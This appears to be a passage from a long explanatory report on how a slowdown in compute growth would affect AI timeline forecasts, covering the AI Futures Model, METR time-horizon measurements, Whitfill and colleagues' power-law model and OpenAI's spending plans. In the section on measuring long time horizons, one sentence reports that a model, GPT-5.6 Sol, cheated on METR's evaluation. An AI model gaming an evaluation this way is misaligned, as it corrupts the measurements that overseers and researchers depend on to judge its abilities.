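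Titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that the model had very little empirical validation and that nothing in the data supported the superexponential curve. The forecasters agreed that more validation would be good, but thought it was not feasible for a model that includes all the factors they consider important.

This dispute bears directly on the slowdown. Lifland says that he set the ratio between successive doublings at about 0.9 because it seemed reasonable. If the first doubling takes a time $d$ at a constant rate of progress, all later doublings together take

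$$d\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=10\,d.$$

Under the superexponential assumption, for which titotal saw no evidence, a first doubling of four months makes the time horizon infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. Counting from April 2025, that is August 2028, too early for a slowdown in 2029 to delay it. The assumption therefore made the forecast nearly insensitive to later compute growth.

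A mistake in the original model worked in the same direction, putting the milestone too early and further ahead of the break. The model assumed that if AI made research go twice as fast at a given moment, software would keep improving twice as fast from then on. This ignored the diminishing returns to research that the Full Takeoff Model includes. Lifland gives the extreme case of an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold but achieves very little because it arrives when algorithms are already close to their limits.

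### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, the single model that replaced the group's separate forecasts in December 2025. Its main milestone, the Automated Coder, is easier to reach than a superhuman coder because the AI only has to replace the human coders as they are, not a much faster and more numerous version of them.

The model takes compute and human labour as time series fixed in advance, and growth in both slows. The blog post announcing the model describes how this slowdown affects the forecast dates but doesn't list yearly growth rates.

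A reader who had gone through the model with two of its makers summarised the equations in a comment on the post. The developer divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. With $S$ for software efficiency, effective compute $E$ follows from

$$E = C_{\text{train}}\,S,\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=S^{\,1-\beta}\;T\,X.$$

$T$ is research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. $X$ is the rate at which the developer gets experiments done, and $\beta$ describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. The experiments need both chips and people, or AI that does the people's work:

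$$X=\Bigl[\alpha\,\bigl(C_{\text{exp}}^{\,0.65}\bigr)^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(L^{\,0.5}\bigr)^{\rho}\Bigr]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho\approx-0.155.$$

$C_{\text{exp}}$ is experiment compute, $L$ is coding labour and $\alpha$ is the weight of compute. The exponents of 0.65 and 0.5 mean that doubling either input less than doubles its contribution. The negative $\rho$ makes the two inputs complements, so a shortage of either limits progress even when the other is plentiful.

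A slowdown in chips therefore slows the growth of effective compute in two ways, through the training run and through the experiments that improve algorithms. The April 2025 model included only the first effect, because labour was its only input to software progress. That omission was odd, since Dean had described experiment compute as an increasingly important bottleneck in the same project, and had projected that the share of the leading company's compute used for experiments would rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027.

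An example shows how the second effect works. Suppose $\alpha$ is one half, compute grows by 3.4x a year and coding labour doubles every year. With $\rho$ so close to zero, the growth of $X$ is roughly a weighted average of the growth of its inputs, or a continuous rate of

$$0.5\times0.65\times\ln 3.4+0.5\times0.5\times\ln 2\approx0.57.$$

If research taste stays the same, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at $0.57/\beta$. With $\beta=0.52$, software efficiency grows 3x a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress, and effective compute grows 10x a year.

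If compute growth falls to 1.7x a year, the rate that follows from Dean's limit on wafers, and labour grows by only 1.2x a year, the growth rate of $X$ drops to 0.22 and software efficiency ends up growing by 1.5x a year. This happens gradually because the developer still has easy improvements left from its years of fast growth. Software efficiency grows by 2x a year two years after the break and by 1.7x after five. Effective compute grows by 0.53 OOMs a year after two years, 0.46 after five, and 0.41 in the long run. So even an abrupt break in 2030 would not have its full effect on algorithms until well into the 2030s. AI that does a growing share of the coding, or chooses better experiments, would offset some of the slowdown.

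The same reader asked why the model fixes the division of compute between training, experiments and AI coders, when a company would choose the best one. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's makers, answered that it is unclear what "best" means here. To maximize its effective compute at the end of a year, a developer would put all its compute into experiments first and then switch it all to training, which looks nothing like what companies do. Fixed proportions are simpler, but they prevent the developer in the model from responding to a chip shortage by moving chips to where they are most useful.

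### What slower compute adds to the date

With Lifland's median parameters, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The superexponential version of the old one put it in January 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the difference of five years as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration of research by AI before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Updated estimates of other parameters, mostly on how the time horizon grows | about 1 year |
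| Slower growth in the compute and labour series | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to software progress | about 1 year |

The two changes that concern compute account for about two of the five years. The largest correction, for diminishing returns and AI's smaller contribution to research, doesn't concern compute directly, but it makes compute matter more by moving the milestone later. Slower compute growth in the late 2020s could hardly delay a milestone due in January 2027, but it has several years to affect one due around 2030.

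The length of the delay from a slowdown also depends on the shape of the time horizon curve. Lifland now puts 90% weight on superexponential growth, with a wide range for its strength. He estimates that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of roughly 125 years of work, which others inside and outside the project consider far too high.

An AI with a time horizon of one hour at the start of 2026 would need about 18 doublings to reach 125 working years of 2,000 hours each. In this example, the first doubling takes 0.4 OOMs of effective compute, or about five months at a growth rate of 1 OOM a year. The table compares a constant growth rate with one that halves at the start of 2030, and leaves out any help from AI itself.

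| Each doubling takes, relative to the last | OOMs needed | Date with constant growth | Date if growth halves in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times as much | 3.4 | mid-2029 | mid-2029 |
| 0.95 times as much | 4.8 | late 2030 | mid-2031 |
| the same | 7.2 | early 2033 | mid-2036 |
| 1.05 times as much | 11.3 | early 2037 | mid-2044 |

The slowdown causes no delay in the first row, less than a year in the second, about three years in the third and about seven in the last. Nobody has data that could settle which row is right. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note, reports that changing this parameter alone can move the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Its author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and prefers direct measures of how much AI speeds up work. Kokotajlo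 tested the same assumption with his own parameters. Pure exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034, but if the time horizon doubled every four months, as it had recently, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030 even with exponential growth.

Kokotajlo doubts that the time horizon will keep growing at its recent pace. He suspects that the pace came from developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Once reinforcement learning accounts for most of the training compute, developers can no longer expand it faster than the total, and he expects growth in the time horizon to slow towards its long-run average. Compute would then improve capabilities more slowly before any shortage of chips.

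### Medians before the slowdown, tails after it

Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 in the December 2025 model. He moved it to mid-2032 in his own forecast, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because training data may run short. That forecast gives a 10% chance of the milestone by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

The distribution is very lopsided, with the 10th percentile five years before the median and the 90th more than fifty years after it. The model's own 90th percentile was 2062. Lifland used his judgement to add 23 years to it, but added less than two years to the median.

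As in the Direct Approach model, compute growth after 2030 affects almost only the later part of the forecast distribution. Half of all simulations reach the Automated Coder by late 2030, so changing compute growth after that date cannot move the median. But the 90th percentile comes after three decades of slow growth. If effective compute grew by 0.4 OOMs a year from 2032, it would gain 12 OOMs by 2062. At 0.3 OOMs a year, the same gain would take until 2072. A difference of 0.1 OOMs a year, which nobody can forecast for the 2040s, therefore moves the 90th percentile by ten years.

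The forecasters trust this part of the model least. Their rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, and they write that they would not confidently extrapolate the time horizon for thirty years. Some of their simulations still run into the 2050s and beyond, because a probability distribution has to account for the remaining cases.

Lifland's adjusted median puts more than half of his probability after 2030, so a slowdown matters to much of his forecast. It matters less to Kokotajlo's. In December 2025 he put his median for the Automated Coder in 2030, a year later than the median from his version of the model, and gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

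### The updates of 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a revision that responds to the complaints about the time horizon. It still uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, but it adds two other methods. It also defines an Automated Coder more practically, as an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up.

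The first new method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters assume that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes

$$\log_2 19\approx4.2\ \text{doublings, or about 21 months,}$$

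and puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

The inputs are uncertain. In surveys by Anthropic, employees' estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study measured a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as about the lowest plausible value. Even from there, if the doubling time stays at five months, the same calculation needs nearly nine doublings and ends in the spring of 2030, around when compute growth is supposed to slow.

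This simple calculation assumes a constant doubling time, so it includes no slowdown. The full model includes one because it ties uplift to effective compute, which depends on the compute and labour series.

The second new method uses the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks and has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect from a company that has just built an Automated Coder. They prefer this method to extrapolating revenue over time because it can reflect a slowdown in data centre construction. They also assume revenue growth will soon fall from the 10x a year that Anthropic has managed for several years, and use 5x to 7x as the current rate.

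All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo sees as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The estimates are not fully independent, because the forecasters chose the parameters themselves and admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his parameters for it. The agreement is not evidence about whether compute growth will slow. Each method estimates how much effective compute the milestone requires, but all three use the same projection of compute and labour to work out when developers will have it, so an error in that projection would affect all three dates.

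Halstead calls the projection's input series "somewhat rough" and notes that nobody has updated them since December 2025, although he has become more optimistic about AI investment since then. Faster chip growth in the late 2020s would bring the model's dates forward, so the outdated series probably make its near-term projections slightly too slow. Newer figures would not necessarily change the later years, when limits on chip factories matter more than investment.

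With Halstead's parameters, the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Compute growth after 2030 therefore affects only 30% of the simulations, and in about a third of those the Automated Coder arrives after 2035. Halstead finds the model's figures overconfident and lowers them to 60% and 80%, which leaves a 40% chance of arrival after the start of 2030.

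The group also compares actual progress with the scenario. Progress in 2026 has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo calculates that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. This method includes no slowdown in compute growth because it only stretches the timeline of a scenario that ends before one could happen.

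All of these forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as technically possible. The forecasters had not made this clear before, though some already assumed it. The slowdown in the model's series therefore comes from limits on money, people and chips. Government restrictions on AI development would cause further delay, which the dates do not include.

### After the Automated Coder

Compute growth in the 2030s matters more for the stages after the Automated Coder, which is also where the two generations of models differ most. The takeoff forecast of April 2025 assumed that OpenBrain got no more chips. Lifland told AXRP that they estimated how many years human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided this by AI's speed-up of research. At five times the speed, for instance, three years of human work would take about seven months. A slowdown in compute growth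 cannot change this forecast, because it already assumes no growth.

The AI Futures Model includes growth in compute after the milestone, but progress in the model can accelerate without it if AI's research taste improves fast enough. Suppose each OOM of software efficiency improves AI's research taste by $m$ OOMs, and each further OOM of software efficiency takes $\beta$ OOMs more accumulated research. If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, the gain in taste from each improvement more than offsets the extra research the next one takes, so progress accelerates without any new chips. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, a form of software-only singularity.

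With Lifland's median parameters from December 2025, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In some of the others, the intelligence explosion stalls, and the developer needs more compute to reach superintelligence. The median simulation takes about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, according to a reader's summary. If the Automated Coder arrives in late 2030, most of those five years fall in the period of slower compute growth. The slowdown can therefore delay the median date for superintelligence even where it doesn't change the median date for the Automated Coder.

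One of the model's makers tested this in the comments on the December post. He delayed the Automated Coder in several different ways, for example by making the time horizon grow more slowly or raising the length of task required, and compared how long the model then took to reach superintelligence:

| Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
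| December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

The time between the two milestones was almost the same however he caused the delay. For comparison, the gap was 2.7 years in a run where each doubling of the time horizon took 0.9 times as much progress as the last, which makes the Automated Coder arrive much earlier. He concluded that a later takeoff is slower mostly because compute grows more slowly by then. He added that moving the milestone also changes the model's schedule for automating coding tasks, and that he had not separated the two effects.

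The model predicts a slower takeoff if the Automated Coder arrives late, because research progress in the model depends on how fast compute is growing. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right. He thinks takeoff might instead be extremely fast, because developers will have accumulated a vast number of chips by then. What they could do with those chips depends on whether the first Automated Coder wastes compute, as he suspects it would, leaving large and easy savings to find.

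The fixed series also leave out any new chips that AI would help to design, build or pay for, which the Full Takeoff Model includes. The forecasters correct for this by hand. Lifland raises the probability that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%, chiefly because AI could automate chip research, chip production and the wider economy. In each simulation, Halstead randomly limits takeoff to two, five or ten years, or sets no limit. The model's series can therefore include a compute slowdown lasting into the 2040s, but in three quarters of Halstead's simulations the slowdown cannot hold back AI for more than ten years after the Automated Coder.

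The August 2026 version of the model also simulates the leading company's training run. In earlier versions, a better algorithm improved the company's AI as soon as researchers found it. Now the company must first train a model with it, which takes time and chips. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters added the simulation while working on a proposal to slow AI development, and they can now use the model to estimate how much a policy that reduced developers' compute would delay each milestone.

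## What happens to AI task length if compute growth slows?

The AI Futures Model uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute a distant milestone requires. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the time horizon itself and use OpenAI's spending plans to calculate how long a slowdown would delay each milestone.

### The trend before any slowdown

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to the logarithm of the time the task takes a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is shorter, because models succeed more often at short tasks. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that a time horizon of a week means an AI can work alone for a week.

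From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), extends this trend from OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024 and had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A month of work, about 167 hours, is eight doublings longer. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach it in autumn 2029. METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow this growth "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms partly making up for it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to estimate how much it would slow.

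### Two equations

Let $Y$ be the 50% time horizon, $C$ training compute, $E$ experiment compute and $A$ the gain from better algorithms. The model of Whitfill and colleagues consists of

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},\qquad \lambda,\beta>0.$$

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, $AC$, and $F$ can be any smooth function. The second equation has the same form as the AI Futures Model's equation for software efficiency, but its only input is experiment compute. $\beta$ again stands for how much harder improvements become.

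Write $g$ for the continuous growth rate of each quantity. Differentiating the logarithm of the first equation gives

$$g_Y=\gamma\,(g_C+g_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same.

The next step replaces $g_A$. Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. Growth in experiment compute raises this rate, and growth in $A$ lowers it. The rate stops changing when the two effects cancel, which happens when $\lambda g_E=\beta g_A$, or

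$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

So in the long run algorithms improve at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute, whatever their starting point.

Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's total R&D compute, $R=C+E$. All three then grow at the same rate, and

$$g_Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R.$$

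If the time horizon and R&D compute have both grown at constant rates, $\gamma$ must have been constant too. This requires $F$ to be a power law, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth falls from 3.3x a year to 1.8x, which halves it on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time of the time horizon rises from seven months to fourteen.

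This result needs several assumptions, and each of them can fail:

| Assumption | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| The time horizon has grown at a constant rate. | It has grown faster since 2024. |
| R&D compute has grown at a constant rate. | Outsiders have to guess which chips OpenAI used, at what price and how fully. |
| The time horizon depends only on the effective compute used for training. | Models such as o1 also improve by using more compute for each answer. |
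| Experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. | Researchers, or AI that does their work, may matter as well. |
| Training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute. | Developers can move chips from one to the other. |
| Algorithmic progress adjusts at once when compute growth changes. | The adjustment takes time. |
| The power law continues to hold for longer tasks. | The evidence covers only 2019 to 2025. |

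Whitfill and colleagues justify assuming instant adjustment by noting that compute is growing so fast that half of any gap closes within months. They expect this to take slightly longer after a slowdown. But in their equation, the speed of adjustment is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If that rate falls to a third of its earlier value, closing half the gap takes three times as long, so six months becomes a year and a half. In the first years after the slowdown, algorithms would therefore improve faster than the formula predicts, so the published delays are probably a little too long.

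### The test on two model families

The power law can be tested before compute growth slows. If several models use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, a log-log plot of their time horizons against training compute should be a straight line with slope $\gamma$. Other families of models, each with its own algorithms, should have the same slope.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, and its developers changed little else between them. They estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points but allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The common slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation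 ($R^2 = 0.906$).

The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the largest model had too little data for its size and used its compute inefficiently. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published formula for training loss, a measure of prediction error, and replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. This raised the $R^2$ to 0.949.

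The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. Combined with an earlier estimate by Ho and Whitfill that $\lambda/\beta$ is about 0.95 for OpenAI, this slope implies that the time horizon should grow about 0.89 times as fast as R&D compute on a logarithmic scale. That roughly matches history, since the two have grown at nearly the same rate.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and some flattening remains at the top even after the correction. A good fit would also be consistent with other models in which $\gamma$ is constant. And because the test holds algorithms fixed, it cannot check their most contestable assumption, that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

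The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, since any growth in the time horizon that training compute does not explain must come from algorithms. This comes to 3.5x a year, close to Epoch AI's 3x, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9x to 37x, so the agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To turn the proportion into dates, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, excluding compute used to serve customers, from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's projection of its computing costs, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute after 2030 would keep growing as fast as in the last year of the projection.

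If compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend predicts, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability about two years later.

As in the other models, the slowdown delays the most distant milestones most. An example in which the trend slows abruptly once comes close to the published figures. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months until mid-2027 and every 21 months afterwards, a milestone due in mid-2028 on the old trend arrives in mid-2030, and one due in mid-2029 arrives in mid-2033. Each additional year on the old trend adds two years of delay.

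| Milestone | Date on the old trend | Date in the example | Delay in the example | Published delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | 2 years | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | autumn 2029 | early 2034 | 4.4 years | 4 years |
| One month, 80% | autumn 2030 | early 2037 | 6.4 years | 7 years |

Requiring higher reliability delays a milestone, just as requiring a longer task does. On the old trend, the table puts the 80% reliability milestone a year after the 50% one. This gap follows a forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which estimates it at around a year at the long-run rate and a few months at the faster recent rate. With the slowdown, the one-year gap grows to three years.

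The same post advises against extending the trend much beyond one month of work, because by then AI may speed up research and compute growth may slow. The discussion of *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* includes a separate estimate based on the cost of data centres. Under that estimate, AI in 2030–2032 would have passed the one-month mark at 50% reliability but not at 80%. Scaling would slow further after that because a 5 GW campus would already cost about $200 billion.

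### The robustness checks

Whitfill and colleagues first add researchers to the equation for algorithmic progress. With $L$ for labour and $a$ for its weight,

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}\left(E^{1-a}L^{a}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

If hiring slows as much as compute, halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. Hiring could plausibly slow this much, since both depend on the same investment. If hiring continues at its past pace, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

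The difference is small even though labour has a weight of 0.67, twice that of experiment compute. This is because OpenAI's staff has grown by only 1.6x a year, much more slowly than its compute. If AI systems also counted as labour, total labour could grow far faster than the number of employees, and the check would no longer support the result.

The next check concerns how a developer divides its compute between training and experiments. Assuming constant shares causes no error if the two grow equally fast, or if the developer divides its compute according to the returns from each, which with $\lambda/\beta=0.95$ means an almost equal split. Whitfill and colleagues find both conditions plausible, but elsewhere they assume that training takes only a tenth of R&D compute. The result therefore depends on training and experiments growing at similar rates.

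Training compute and R&D compute may not grow at the same rate during a shortage, because a developer can move chips from experiments to its final training run. If R&D compute grew by 1.5x a year and training compute by 2x, the time horizon would grow about a third faster than the simple formula predicts. This faster growth could not last, because training's share of R&D compute would rise from a tenth to nearly a third in four years.

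Of the checks, allowing for diminishing returns changes the forecast most. The Llama and Qwen data flatten at the top, which might mean that each further tenfold increase in compute has a smaller effect than the last. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the slope to fall as compute grows, the fit improved slightly, to an $R^2$ of 0.972. They then chose $\lambda/\beta$ so that the new version still matched the time horizons of past models.

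If returns diminish, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven. Each milestone requires more compute, so developers have more progress left to make when growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat the delay in their main forecast as a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

The choice between these cases depends on a few data points. The more flexible curve has an extra parameter, so it had to fit at least as well as the simpler one, and the large models that produce the bend may have underperformed for reasons specific to their training. The check shows how sensitive the forecast is to a slight curve in the data, but it is weak evidence for the longer delay.

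### Faster doubling in 2026

The assumption of a constant seven-month doubling time has not held up. In January, METR (2026) used a new set of tasks to estimate that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on its old tasks. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's account of that update, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

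AI reached a one-week time horizon nearly two years before mid-2028, the date implied by the old trend with no slowdown. This undermines the forecast's ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth, but it doesn't test how the time horizon responds to slower compute growth, because compute growth has not yet slowed much. The time horizon's doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of 10x a year, almost twice the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Meanwhile, OpenAI's compute grew about as fast as before, by roughly 3x a year in gigawatts and 4x in chip performance from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. How this affects the forecast delays depends on why the ratio changed.

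The speed-up may have been a one-time gain. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, attributes it to reinforcement learning, as Kokotajlo does. It estimates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make models' time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. The post forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

After a one-time gain, the old ratio applies again, but from a higher level. A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, or two years of progress at the old pace. In the example above, where each doubling takes 21 months after the break, it brings a late milestone forward by almost six years. Each further doubling would still take three times as long as before the break.

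Another possibility is that each increase in compute now lengthens AI's time horizon more than it used to. Halving compute growth would still halve growth in the time horizon, but AI would reach more milestones before the slowdown. A one-month time horizon is about two doublings above one week, so at the recent pace a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay it at 50% reliability, though it could still delay longer time horizons.

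The proportion would not hold if AI had begun to do the research. METR's researchers predicted in 2025 that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and the new measurements are in that range. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises a November 2026 study in which METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR ruled out additional compute as the cause. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. If METR is right, compute growth alone no longer sets the pace of algorithmic progress, and slower compute growth would reduce growth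 in the time horizon by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

### Long time horizons are hard to measure

These changes in the doubling time are only as reliable as the measurements. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so METR had little evidence of the limits of its abilities. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only estimate that the time horizon was at least 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. It also reports that METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated.

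The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR often has few successful human attempts at a task, and for some tasks it has none and relies on an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people.

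This is fairly good news for the forecast, which depends on growth rates. But an error in the task length itself shifts the forecast dates more after a slowdown. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take about eight months at the old pace and two years at 21 months per doubling.

The choice of curve affects the gap between reliability levels. METR (2026) found in March that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to the same model, the ratio between its two time horizons would shrink by a factor of three. In the example with the slowdown, that would bring the dates for 50% and 80% reliability nearly three years closer together. The long delay at 80% is therefore partly a result of the statistical method chosen.

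*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a problem for the power law. It estimates from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time the task takes people, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the line is nearly straight. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

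GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 of about 40, so much of the progress between them was within this easy range. The ratio that Whitfill and colleagues estimate from history includes that progress, so it may overstate how much compute helps with longer tasks. A smaller effect on longer tasks would, on its own, delay the later milestones. So far, other causes have outweighed this, since the time horizon grew faster after o1 than before.

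Unlike many real tasks, METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside OpenAI show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. By this measure the 50% time horizon is still no more than a few hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's figure. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs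 finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict if extended.

If the milestone is a month of ordinary research work instead of a month-long task with a checkable answer, AI is therefore further from it, and more of the remaining growth in task length would come after compute growth slows. A tenfold increase in task length again takes two years at the old pace and nearly six after the slowdown, but here that time is added to the forecast. Faster doubling on METR's tasks makes the forecast earlier, and slower progress on real tasks makes it later.

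### OpenAI's larger spending projections

OpenAI has also raised the spending plans behind the forecast. In February 2026 it told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. By July the projection had risen to around $750 billion through 2030, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*, and a presentation from the same month listed $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

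These totals include spending on serving customers, which does not lengthen time horizons in the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training. If all the money added since then went to serving customers, the model's time horizon forecast would not change.

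If OpenAI's R&D compute were instead twice its 2025 projection in every future year, the time horizon would be about twice as long, since it has grown at nearly the same rate as compute. A milestone due before the break would arrive about 7 months sooner, and one due afterwards about 21 months sooner in the example. The delays would shrink, but the time horizon would grow no faster after the break than in the original forecast, because doubling every year's compute leaves its growth rate unchanged.

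The year-to-year growth of compute therefore matters more than the total. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* quotes a report in which OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rises from just over $25 billion in 2026 to $121 billion in 2028 and slightly more in 2029, then falls below $100 billion in 2030. (The quoted text has "million", evidently a mistake.) If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, research compute grows about 3x a year until 2028, 1.4x in 2029 and at most 1.1x in 2030.

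Whitfill and colleagues extend the growth rate of the projection's last year indefinitely. With these figures, their rule implies that the time horizon doubles only about once every seven years after 2030. A company's plan to become profitable in 2030 is poor evidence about compute growth in 2040, so this result is more a product of the rule than evidence about AI progress. The forecast for the most distant milestones depends heavily on one year of OpenAI's financial plan, which the company has revised several times since.

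OpenAI also may not spend this much. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March could run out in 2028, the year the original projection slows. A Chinese-language article on the news site DoNews (Yang, 2026) reports an estimate by Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler, who adds up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and gets $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. His estimate assumes that suppliers build every data centre on schedule.

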